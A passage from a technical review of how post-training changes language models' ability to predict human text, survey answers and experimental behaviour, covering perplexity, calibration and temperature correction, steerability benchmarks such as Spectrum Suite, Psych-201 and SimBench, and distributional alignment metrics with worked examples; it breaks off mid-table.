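In a control relevant to the self-predictability argument, Sui had the tuned Llama 3.1 8B score continuations by four other tuned models. Its log-loss on human text was only 2 to 16% higher than on the models' text. If Gemma's prose were predictable only because it was bland, another model should have predicted it easily too. Every model has some advantage on its own samples, but the gap shrank enough to suggest that much of the confidence is specific to the model that wrote the text, as it must be if Li and colleagues' account is right.

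Within the OLMo 2 family, tuning raised Sui's ratio by 38% at 7 billion parameters and by 8% at 32 billion, which is the direction the capacity explanation predicts. But tuning barely changed the ratio for Llama 3.1 8B, which is also small, so capacity explains at most part of the increase.

### Prompt format and choice of text

Kang and colleagues prompted the base and tuned models in each pair differently. The base model received a bare transcript that ended with the next speaker's name, while the tuned model received an instruction, in chat format, to continue as that person. The gaps they measured between the two models therefore reflect both post-training and the difference in prompts.

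That could inflate the figures for Qwen3 in particular. Its tuned models can write a block of reasoning before they reply, so they may assign a low probability to any human comment placed at the start of their turn, whatever its topic. If the opening token has a probability of $10^{-8}$, it adds 18.4 to the total loss. Over a 20-token comment, that is 0.92 per token, enough to multiply perplexity by 2.5 even if the model predicts the other 19 tokens well.

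Format can also reverse the result. Naous and colleagues measured the untrained Llama pairs on WildChat as well, where the 8-billion-parameter base model had a perplexity of 98.3 and the tuned model 26.2. Kang and colleagues got 4.3 for the base model and 5.3 for the tuned model with the closely related Llama 3.1. Unlike Kang and colleagues, Naous and colleagues scored opening messages, which have little or no context before them, and they had chosen the tuned models' prompts for low perplexity on similar conversations.

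The 8-billion-parameter base model also did far worse than the 1-billion-parameter one, which scored 37.7. A larger model from the same developer should not be that much worse at predicting the same messages, so an unfamiliar layout is a likely cause. The cleanest comparison would give the base and tuned models the same plain text, repeat the test in the tuned model's chat format, and report the loss at each position so that an unusually high loss on the first token would be visible.

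The size of the gap also depends on the text. Tuning multiplied the perplexity of Qwen3 14B by 1.7 on WildChat and by 14 on MultiWOZ. For Mistral Small, the factor was between 1.04 and 1.30 on all five corpora. Averaging over corpora would hide this variation, and reporting only WildChat would make Qwen3's tuning look fairly harmless.

Contamination is a subtler problem. If the base model memorised a test document during pretraining and tuning weakened that memory, perplexity rises even if the model's general predictive skill is unchanged. Li and colleagues tested on news and papers from after the models' development and still found the gap. Sui used paywalled stories and a collection released in 2025, which makes memorisation unlikely but not impossible. Reddit threads and public chat logs offer much weaker protection against it.

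### Separating overconfidence from lost prediction

A tuned model might still respond to all the right evidence and merely be overconfident. Suppose half of a set of letters date from 1894 and half from today, and at a certain point the older writers put "shall" 80% of the time and the modern ones 20%, with "will" as the only alternative. One model responds to the date too strongly, giving "shall" a probability of 98% in old letters and 2% in modern ones. Another ignores the date and always gives it 50%.

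| Model | "Shall" in 1894 letters | "Shall" in modern letters | Perplexity | After temperature correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates the date | 98% | 2% | 2.22 | 1.65 |
| Ignores the date | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The model that ignores the date has lower raw perplexity than the exaggerating model, but a temperature correction reverses the order. The researcher picks the sampling temperature $T$ that gives the lowest log-loss on one set of human text, then scores the model on another set at that temperature. At $T=2.8$, the exaggerating model's 98% becomes 80%. The other model's probabilities don't distinguish between the letters, but no temperature improves them because they are already calibrated. When the model gives "shall" a 50% probability, the word does follow half the time.

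In general, log-loss can be split into calibration error, which comes from probabilities that are too high or too low, and refinement error, which remains even after perfect recalibration. For choices between two options, *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) explains that changing the temperature does not change refinement error, because the mapping from old probabilities to new ones is one-to-one. Any improvement in log-loss is therefore a reduction in calibration error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) proves for a simplified classifier that the loss left after the best rescaling is exactly the refinement error.

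A single temperature will rarely remove all the calibration error when the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. A model may be overconfident in dialogue and underconfident in legal prose, and no single value of $T$ fixes both. So even when a base model and its tuned version each have their own fitted temperature, the remaining gap between them can include some miscalibration. But the part of the gap that the correction removes was not a loss of predictive ability.

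The correction is likely to matter. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) notes that token probabilities are often much worse calibrated after RLHF than before. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tested general-purpose models as content moderators, the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and a single fitted value cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Those were yes-or-no decisions, though, and the right temperature for a short story could be quite different. Kang and colleagues report raw perplexities, which don't show how much of Qwen3's loss on Reddit is due to overconfidence.

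Temperature also never changes the order in which a model ranks the possible tokens. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tried to make twelve models sample from specified distributions. Even with the best temperature for each prompt, ten of them stayed further from the target than versions fine-tuned for the task.

Li and colleagues used the Shannon Game to test whether overconfidence explained their results. In this game, a model guesses the next word, starting with the one it rates most probable, and the score is the number of wrong guesses before the right one. The score therefore depends only on how the model ranks the words. On the last words of narrative passages, Llama 2 70B made an average of 6.2 wrong guesses before tuning and 8.6 after. The average for the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 7.6 to 10.0. Adjusting the temperature can't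 reverse these increases because it doesn't change the ranking.

The larger model's top choice was exactly right 66.5% of the time, down only slightly from 67.6%. Most of the damage was to its ranking of less likely words. This matters for conditionability because the word used by a particular author or in a particular period is often not the most likely one overall.

### What post-training forgets

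Worse prediction could also come from lost knowledge. A model that can no longer recall who held an office in 1894 will predict text about that year badly, even if it handles the style well. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) looked for this loss in nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a training stage. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before and wrongly after, since an average score can stay level while a model loses some facts and gains others.

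Lucky guesses inflate the count of questions that a model answers correctly before training and incorrectly after. On a four-option test where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, correct guesses make up 6.7% of all answers before training, according to the paper's formula. If guesses before and after training are independent, 30% of those become wrong, so chance alone moves 2% of all questions from right to wrong. Harmon and colleagues subtract this 2% from the count.

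They found low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning (moderate means 10 to 20% of questions), with the most in culture and general knowledge. Reasoning training applied directly to base models gave a similar pattern, with high forgetting on culture and large gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models generally forgot less after instruction tuning.

Even these figures may overstate how much knowledge the models lost. Harmon and colleagues warn that a model can start getting a question wrong because it fails to use knowledge it still has. In one mathematics model, most of the apparent forgetting came from poor adherence to the prompt, including bursts of random multilingual text. Tuned models seem to keep most of their factual knowledge, so forgotten facts are unlikely to explain a sixfold rise in perplexity on Reddit comments.

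Reinforcement learning can make good text less probable without the model forgetting any facts. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked the base model's own solutions to mathematics problems during RLVR and found that their perplexity rose, whether they were correct or incorrect. Training concentrated probability on a few correct solutions at the expense of others, whereas the theoretical optimum would have made every correct solution more probable. A model wrote these solutions, so the result is not direct evidence about human prose, but it shows the same narrowing in a domain where correctness is easy to check.

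### Tokens that depend on the source

Perplexity gives every token equal weight, and many tokens would be about the same whoever wrote the text. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 tokens in the Boston letter depend heavily on its date, and a model that doesn't use the date gives each of them a tenth of the probability it should. The extra loss is $20\times2.3=46$, or 0.046 per token, and perplexity rises by less than 5%. A slight change in how the model predicts commas could change perplexity as much. A tuned model with nearly the same perplexity as its base may therefore have lost much of its ability to use the date.

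Context does, however, affect the predictability of many tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) doubled the amount of preceding text that models could see, and in almost all settings more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict. Distant context carries much more information than the author's identity, so this figure is only a rough upper estimate of how many tokens depend on the source. Still, it suggests that the source has a weak effect on many tokens as well as a strong effect on a few.

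Averaging can hide glaring errors. If a model gives a crucial word a probability of 0.001, the log-loss on that word is 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.0007 to the per-token average in a document of 10,000 tokens. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model can make a confident mistake on an input while its average log-loss on that input gets arbitrarily close to zero. It also shows that perplexity tends to favour less confident predictors, which is another reason to correct the temperature before comparing a base model with an assistant.

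One remedy is to give more weight to the tokens that matter. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) describes LongPPL, which weights each token by comparing predictions made with long and short contexts. LongPPL did not help in that paper's tests, where the texts were short. A version for conditionability could weight each token by how much its prediction changes when the source of the text is stated.

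A simpler remedy is to measure how much the log-loss on real text falls when the prompt describes its source. Naous and colleagues scored each model with and without a short summary of what the user wanted. On their second set of conversations, the summary cut the perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter base model from 90.0 to 40.9, a fall of 0.79 in log-loss. The tuned model predicted the messages better with or without the summary, but the summary cut its perplexity only from 40.3 to 36.3, a fall of 0.10 in log-loss.

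At 1 billion parameters, the tuned model gained slightly more than the base model (0.52 against 0.45), so the pattern does not hold at every size. The summary may also have helped the base models simply by indicating the type of document. Scoring the same messages with a summary from a different conversation would test this, because the wrong summary would indicate the format just as well but should make the user's actual words harder to predict.

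## Learning a new source from examples in the prompt

A prompt can show examples of a source's output instead of describing the source. In one task that Sorensen and colleagues use, a model sees which of three flights a synthetic traveller chose on several occasions and then predicts the next choice. In the paper's sample prompt, the traveller picks a flight with the most stops on offer in all ten choices. Most people prefer to fly direct, so a model that knows what travellers usually want starts with the wrong expectation and must let the examples override it to predict the eleventh choice.

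Sorensen and colleagues call this ability in-context steerability. It requires a model to give some probability to many possible sources before seeing any examples, and then to shift those probabilities as far as the examples warrant. The two-writers illustration involved the same kind of updating, but here the source can be new to the model, such as a particular person.

People also use examples in prompts to draw out an ability the model already has, which Sorensen and colleagues call capability elicitation. For example, a base model that sees three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" will usually label a fourth correctly. It could already tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the examples only showed it what the task was. A tuned model can often do the same from an instruction alone. It can therefore score well on ordinary benchmarks that include examples in the prompt,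 even if it is bad at learning anything new from those examples.

### Spectrum Suite

Sorensen and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, to measure steerability. Many of the tasks consist of one person's responses, such as survey answers, film ratings or judgements of whether a comment is sarcastic. Others contain interchangeable texts, such as haiku, or draws from a random process, such as a biased coin. A prompt usually starts with a description $z$ and continues with inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ from a single source. The score for the output that follows $k$ examples is its log-loss given everything before it:

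$$\ell_k=-\log Q(y_k \mid z,\,x_0,y_0,\dots,x_{k-1},y_{k-1},x_k)$$

One task uses the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The task description is only the formula "response ~ question + options", so everything the model learns about the respondent comes from the answers. In the paper's sample, the respondent has no confidence at all in the press, worries a good deal about civil war and is not very happy. A later answer includes a country code, which shows that the respondent is in Serbia.

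The prompts are at most 1,024 tokens long, which is enough for about 21 earlier answers from the survey but only two of the longer written opinions in another task. The reported loss is an average over every number of examples from one to the maximum.

Of the prompt formats tried on the tuned models, Gemma and Qwen did best with one that describes the outputs as possibly coming from a random process and instructs the model to preserve the randomness. For Qwen, this format also places an empty reasoning block before each output, which avoids the problem that may have inflated Qwen3's perplexity on Reddit comments. The tuned Llama did best with the base model's plain prompt.

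### Results for three matched pairs

Sorensen and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Nearly all the rest showed no significant change. Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches.

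On free-text tasks, the tuned models had higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and lower loss in only 2. They were worse even at predicting another chatbot's replies from its earlier ones. Tuning raised the average loss per reply from 125 to 259 for Gemma, from 124 to 169 for Qwen and from 133 to 149 for Llama.

The researchers then ran the same procedure on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Sorensen and colleagues conclude that examples can still elicit a skill from tuned models, but that these models struggle to adapt to a new source. The first claim is less certain than the second, because a tuned model could answer many benchmark questions just as well if it ignored the examples. The benchmarks do show that tuning did not make the models worse at everything.

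The next table gives results for three tasks, with the base model's figure first in each cell. In the number game, a person sees a few numbers from a hidden set, such as 4, 16 and 12, and judges whether another number belongs to it. The model has to predict the person's judgement, even when that judgement isn't sensible.

| Task | Pair | Log-loss | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
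| World Values Survey | Gemma 3 12B | 1.50 → 4.10 | 42.1% → 40.4% | 0.015 → 0.223 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 1.74 → 4.35 | 41.1% → 40.6% | 0.020 → 0.191 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57 → 1.76 | 41.6% → 39.4% | 0.012 → 0.024 |
| Flight choices | Gemma 3 12B | 1.32 → 4.06 | 41.2% → 40.6% | 0.040 → 0.271 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 1.29 → 2.92 | 43.7% → 40.8% | 0.035 → 0.228 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.45 → 1.41 | 42.0% → 40.2% | 0.070 → 0.038 |
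| Number game | Gemma 3 12B | 0.71 → 1.80 | 64.3% → 65.6% | 0.029 → 0.163 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 0.70 → 1.28 | 69.8% → 71.0% | 0.026 → 0.108 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 → 0.77 | 62.5% → 67.5% | 0.024 → 0.017 |

The base models are a fairly weak baseline here. Guessing evenly among three flights gives a loss of $\log 3$, about 1.10, and all three base models had a higher loss than that. Their accuracy was 41 to 44%, above the 33% expected by chance, so the excess loss probably comes partly from probability they gave to text that was not a permitted answer. Still, that accuracy shows that they learned little about these travellers from up to nine examples.

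On tasks with fixed answers, tuning raised the loss in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, but in only 11 of 25 for Llama. In Llama's other comparisons, it made no significant difference in 11 and lowered the loss in 3. A model can evidently become an assistant without getting as much worse at these tasks as Gemma did. Llama was the smallest of the three, so size does not explain its advantage. All three models are small by current standards.

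### Why loss rose so much more than accuracy

On the World Values Survey, tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points but nearly tripled its log-loss, from 1.50 to 4.10. The typical probability it assigned to the respondent's actual answer fell from 22% to 1.7%. Accuracy barely reflects this change because it depends only on which answer the model ranks first. Which model tuning harmed most also depends on the measure, since Llama's accuracy fell more than Gemma's or Qwen's on this task, while its loss rose least.

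Suppose each question has five options and two models each choose the right one 42% of the time. The first gives its top choice a probability of 42% and each other option 14.5%, for an average loss of 1.48. The second gives its top choice 98% and each other option 0.5%. Its average loss is 3.08, because it gives the right option only 0.5% on most questions.

Expected calibration error (ECE) captures the difference between these two models. The researcher sorts the probabilities that a model gave to the answers into ten bins, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and computes

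$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

$n_b$ is the number of probabilities in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number, $\text{conf}(b)$ is the average probability in the bin, and $\text{acc}(b)$ is the fraction of its answers that are right. If we count the probability of every option, a fifth of the second model's probabilities are in the top bin, where the average probability is 98% but only 42% of the answers are right. The other four fifths are in the bottom bin, where the average is 0.5% and 14.5% of the answers are right. The second model's ECE is therefore $0.2\times0.56+0.8\times0.14=0.224$, while the first model's is zero.

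Gemma's ECE on the survey rose from 0.015 to 0.223, so its accuracy, loss and calibration together look much like extreme overconfidence. Gemma and Qwen became worse calibrated on all five tasks, while Llama became better calibrated on four. However, a low ECE doesn't prove that a model is steerable, since the model that ignored the date of a letter was well calibrated.

Newer models can predict the average response well and still show the same lack of spread. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. It found that general-purpose models predicted the average human response more accurately than models trained on behavioural data, but underestimated how much people differ. The comparison does not use matched pairs, so it cannot show whether post-training caused the lack of spread.

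### Strong expectations or failure to learn

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give a model expectations too strong for examples to override. They also list too much training on tasks with a single right answer and overfitting to particular benchmarks as possible causes. The first suggestion resembles the reweighting hypothesis, and the survey figures allow a rough check of its simplest form.

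As with the two writers, the total extra loss from reweighting can't exceed the log of the factor by which tuning cut the respondent's prior weight. Llama's extra loss is 0.19 per answer, or about 4.0 over 21 answers. A roughly 55-fold cut would be enough to explain that, and a cut of that size is quite possible. Gemma's extra loss is 2.60 per answer, or about 55 in total. Reweighting could explain that only if tuning had made this kind of respondent more than $10^{23}$ times less likely.

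Reweighting respondents could explain Llama's result but is unlikely to explain Gemma's or Qwen's. The tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen seem to predict answers overconfidently even after seeing many examples. Measuring how much they learned would require the loss after one, five and twenty answers, with a temperature correction at each point, rather than an average over different numbers of examples.

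*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows that accuracy in reproducing a distribution can decline gradually as more of the weight change from tuning is applied. The researchers subtracted the weights of the Qwen2.5 base model from those of its tuned version and added scaled copies of the difference back to the base. They then measured each resulting model's total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) from a target distribution. The average distance was 0.198 for the base, 0.291 with half the difference added, 0.459 with the full difference and 0.519 with 1.25 times the difference. All versions received the base model's prompt format, so some of the increase could come from the models becoming less adapted to that format.

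### Psych-201 and whole experimental sessions

A prompt of 1,024 tokens can hold little evidence of how one person behaves. Binz, Akata and colleagues used much longer records in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers a participant's entire session, including the instructions, what the participant saw and every response. By the hundredth trial, the model has 99 examples of that person's behaviour.

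In one experiment, people see strings such as "bunkpunk" and "bloodshed" and press one key for real words and another for invented ones. In the paper's example, the participant wrongly marks "seaplane" as invented. To predict this participant well, a model must give some probability to mistakes rather than being certain of the correct answer.

Binz and colleagues measured the models' log-loss on each human response in held-out transcripts. The base models predicted these responses better than the tuned models in all three families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. Using the tuned models' own chat templates made their results worse, especially for Qwen3, so the main comparison uses plain transcripts for every model.

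The results are in Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the values:

$$d=\frac{\text{average loss of tuned model}-\text{average loss of base model}}{\text{standard deviation of the losses}}$$

Averaged across experiments, $d$ was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models, and 0.07 for models with added training on images. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture human shortcuts and biases in reasoning, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

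In the Qwen family, the gap between instruction-tuned models and their bases grew with each generation:

| Generation | Average $d$ |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models improved over the same generations, so they did not cause the decline relative to the base. Binz and colleagues take the trend to mean that newer post-training moves models further from human behaviour. However, the trend comes from one developer, and Qwen's methods changed in many ways at once. The best overall predictor they tested was the base model Qwen2.5-72B, which is older and larger than any base model released for the newest Qwen generations.

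The tuned models were also less accurate than their bases on experiments with a fixed set of choices, so greater determinism cannot be the whole explanation. It could still be important, because the Psych-201 losses could reflect a small fall in accuracy and a large rise in calibration error, as the survey results above do.

### How small the effects are

By a common rule of thumb, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, and all the average gaps above are smaller. If the losses followed bell curves with the same spread, a $d$ of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the tuned model exceeded a randomly chosen loss from the base model 53% of the time. Replacing a base model with its tuned version would not make human-like predictions nonsensical.

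However, the standard deviation in $d$ includes variation unrelated to tuning, because some people and some responses are much harder than others for either model to predict. If the standard deviation were 1 nat per response, a $d$ of 0.11 would mean an extra loss of 0.11 nats per response for the tuned model. Over a session of 100 responses, the base model would then give the participant's actual behaviour about $e^{11}$, or 60,000, times as much probability as the tuned model did. That difference matters for judging which model better explains a whole session, even if it hardly affects the prediction of any one response.

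Psych-201 and Spectrum Suite are also hard to compare because their results are in different units. Gemma's extra 2.60 nats per survey answer can't be compared with a $d$ of 0.11 without the standard deviations needed to convert $d$ into nats. The longer sessions may also give tuned models time to adapt. Average loss by trial number would test this, because adaptation should shrink the gap between base and tuned models as the session goes on.

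### When there is no history to learn from

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, provide some evidence on how well models predict people's decisions as a history of play builds up. They used 120 matched pairs of base and tuned models to predict 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, including bargaining, price negotiation and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They compared the two models in each pair separately for each type of game, and the base model's probabilities correlated more strongly with the decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons. The base model still won about five times as often as it lost when both models received the same plain prompt, and when both received the tuned model's chat template.

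The result reversed when there was no history. Tuned models won about four times as often as base models on one-round games and about twice as often on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of longer games, but this advantage disappeared as the players built up a history.

Shapira and colleagues favour the explanation that tuning biases predictions towards what people ought to do, though this pattern would also make sense if tuned models were bad at learning from a player's earlier moves. In one-round games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution, which matched human choices fairly well. In later rounds, people retaliate and return favours, so that solution becomes a worse guide. Hu and colleagues found a related split in their data on groups of people, where base models did better on questions that divided people and tuned models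 did better on questions where most people agreed.

Both explanations could be partly right, because a longer history gives the models more evidence and also changes how people play. An experiment could separate them by replacing each player's history with another player's from the same game. If the swap hurt the tuned model's predictions less than the base model's, the tuned model would be making less use of the individual player's history.

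### Descriptions of a person

Researchers who simulate people often have no record of their behaviour, so they give the model a description instead. Binz and colleagues tested such descriptions by adding a short interview before each transcript, with questions such as "What is your age?" and the participant's real answers. The interviews also covered gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores where these were available. The descriptions made almost no difference to base or tuned models, with effects from $d=-0.02$ to $d=0.02$. The same was true in experiments on development, where behaviour is known to differ with age.

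It is tempting to conclude that the models can't use descriptions, but even a perfect predictor might have gained little. Let $D$ be the description and $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ the participant's responses. The mutual information $I$ is the amount by which knowing $D$ lowers an ideal predictor's expected log-loss, and over a whole session these savings are limited by the entropy of the description:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} I(Y_k;D\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{k-1})=I(Y_1,\dots,Y_n;D)\le H(D)$$

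Suppose the description gives one of 8 age groups, 2 genders and 16 countries, with all 256 combinations equally likely. Its entropy is then $\log 256$, about 5.5 nats. Psych-201 averages about 125 responses per participant, so the description can save at most 0.044 nats per response. It would save that much only if the responses revealed the person's age, gender and country with certainty. Questionnaire scores carry more information, but they are also loosely related to most of the behaviour in these experiments.

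Averaging over a long session therefore favors examples heavily over descriptions. A few trials can reveal more about how someone performs a task than their age or nationality does, and each further trial adds evidence. A fairer test of descriptions would use only the first few responses and would also test each description on a participant it doesn't describe. Still, the result is evidence against the common practice of adding demographic details to predict individuals, because the details did not improve the models' predictions. They might still improve predictions about groups.

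### Descriptions that determine the answer

Descriptions matter more when they leave little doubt about the right response. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models to prefer one side, then tested whether the models could still answer from the other when the prompt described that side and told them to take it. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both sides, so a model that always chose the same side scored zero.

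The models were highly steerable at first. Training them towards one side with SFT, DPO or RLHF made them progressively less steerable, including on topics absent from the training questions. With RLHF and DPO, they lost more steerability when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weaker. Answers in the models' own words stayed steerable for longer, and some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it, though this ability also declined with further training.

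Dierking and colleagues then asked the models which of the two answers expressed the described view, without asking them to adopt it. Performance on this recognition test often fell at about the same rate as steerability. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed to recognise the right answer, so deliberate refusal can explain only a small share of the failures.

However, brief training on recognition questions restored the ability in Llama models whose recognition and steerability had both fallen close to zero. Both scores rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained preference when the prompt specified no view. This fast recovery suggests that the first round of training had suppressed the ability more than destroyed it. But the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the models may partly have relearned how to read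 that kind of prompt.

This experiment is more controlled than a comparison of released models, because the researchers know what the training rewarded. It is also less realistic, since commercial post-training does not consist of thousands of examples of a single cultural preference. The experiment measures whether a model picks the requested answer from two options, which is closer to following an instruction than to predicting a person. A model could pick the requested answer every time and still be far too certain when predicting how a real collectivist would answer.

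## Matching the opinions of a population

Demographic details did not help models predict individuals in Psych-201, but survey researchers often want to know what share of a population chooses each answer. Suppose that 50% of people favour a new tax, 30% oppose it and 20% are unsure. A model that simulates this population well should give the three answers in roughly those proportions over many runs. Researchers call this match distributional alignment. It differs from accuracy about individuals, which rewards a model for always giving the most common answer.

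### Distance and coverage

The simplest measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance (TVD):

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|P_i-Q_i|$$

$P_i$ is the share of people who choose answer $i$, and $Q_i$ is the model's probability for that answer. TVD is the amount of probability that would have to move between answers to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no answers. If a model assigns probabilities of 96%, 3% and 1% to the three answers on the tax, its TVD from the public is 0.46.

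The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The JS divergence is also 0 for identical distributions, and its maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms. The KL divergence is infinite when a model assigns no probability to an answer that somebody chose, but the JS divergence stays finite because $M$ always assigns that answer some probability. The 96/3/1 model has a JS divergence of 0.22 from the public.

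Coverage is the total probability that a model places on valid answers. A base model might give the three answers 25%, 15% and 10%, and spread the other half over text that doesn't answer the question, such as the next question in a questionnaire. If the researcher rescales the valid answers to add up to 100%, they become 50/30/20, which matches the population exactly. If invalid text counts as a fourth answer, the TVD is 0.5. Low coverage matters little if a researcher can discard invalid output and sample again, since 50% coverage only doubles the number of samples needed. It matters much more in a live conversation, where every reply has to be usable.

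### From OpinionQA to Spectrum Suite

In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) summarises their result as showing that language models over-represented some demographic groups and under-represented others. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models were also closer to the human distribution than tuned ones. Also in 2023, Durmus led a second study, covering many countries, that produced GlobalOpinionQA, which later benchmarks still use. The models in both studies are long out of date.

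Sorensen and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer matched pairs, using seven datasets they had kept out of their own training. The prompt described the setting and asked one question, with no examples. They calculated the probability of every valid answer, rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1, and measured the JS divergence from the real distribution. The table shows five of the datasets, with the base model's figure first in each cell.

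| Dataset | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.094 → 0.270 | 0.088 → 0.274 | 0.108 → 0.163 |
| Habermas (opinions, seven options) | 0.147 → 0.436 | 0.127 → 0.434 | 0.155 → 0.242 |
| New York Times books | 0.063 → 0.328 | 0.088 → 0.344 | 0.061 → 0.247 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.032 → 0.134 | 0.028 → 0.122 | 0.035 → 0.086 |
| Urn (synthetic random draws) | 0.071 → 0.185 | 0.059 → 0.198 | 0.124 → 0.086 |

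Averaged over the three families, the tuned models diverged more on all seven datasets. Tuning helped in only one of the 21 separate comparisons, Llama on the urn task. Sorensen and colleagues attribute most of the added divergence to spiky distributions, in which one answer gets nearly all the probability. Tuning hurt Llama less than Gemma and Qwen, as it did when the models had examples to learn from.

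The tuned models had higher coverage, putting more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, while the base models put only about half there. The base models' advantage therefore applies only to the part of their output that answers the question. But their low coverage is partly due to the prompt. In a different benchmark, Hu and colleagues listed the options, asked for one of them and ended the prompt with an opening bracket. Even a base model with half a billion parameters then put up to 98% of its probability on the listed options.

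### Large tuned models lead on SimBench

That benchmark is SimBench (2025), and its headline result seems to contradict Sorensen and colleagues. It combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and choices between gambles. The participants come from more than 130 countries. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 7,167 questions about broad populations and 6,343 about specific groups. Their score compares the model's TVD with that of a uniform guess $U$, which gives every option the same probability:

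$$S(P,Q)=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect match scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything further from the public than a uniform guess scores below 0. This pointwise score is undefined when people divide evenly, because the denominator is then zero. Hu and colleagues therefore compute the published scores by dividing by the average of $\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)$ over the whole dataset.

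The best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 40.8, which means that it closed about 40% of the gap between a uniform guess and the human answers. No base model scored higher than 15.9. The matched pairs show a clear effect of size:

| Pair | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
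| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |

The tuned model scored higher in seven of 13 pairs, and all seven had at least 12 billion parameters. The most puzzling case is Gemma 3 12B, which both studies tested. Tuning nearly tripled its divergence on GlobalOpinionQA in Spectrum Suite but more than doubled its score on SimBench, which includes questions from the same dataset.

Tuned models did best on ordinary survey questions about attitudes and worse on choices between gambles and on moral dilemmas. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about Machiavellian attitudes and conspiracy beliefs. Hu and colleagues think that training for good behaviour may prevent models from representing people who hold such views. More reasoning before the answer made no meaningful difference, and it lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.6 to 33.1.

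### Token probabilities and verbalised distributions

The contradiction arises mainly because Hu and colleagues measured the two kinds of model differently. For base models, they took the probability of each option's letter as the next token (a token-probability readout). They asked tuned models to write an estimate of the percentage of the group that would choose each option (a verbalised distribution).

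Using whichever readout works best for each model makes sense when the goal is the most accurate forecast. Tuned models' written percentages were consistently more accurate than their token probabilities, which often scored far below zero. But comparing models this way cannot isolate the effect of post-training, because the task changes along with the model.

The readout can make a large difference on the tax question. Suppose a tuned model's token probabilities are 96/3/1, but it writes 55/30/15 when asked for percentages.

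| Distribution | Favour | Oppose | Unsure | TVD from people | Pointwise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 100 |
| Uniform guess | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.167 | 0 |
| Token probabilities | 96% | 3% | 1% | 0.46 | −176 |
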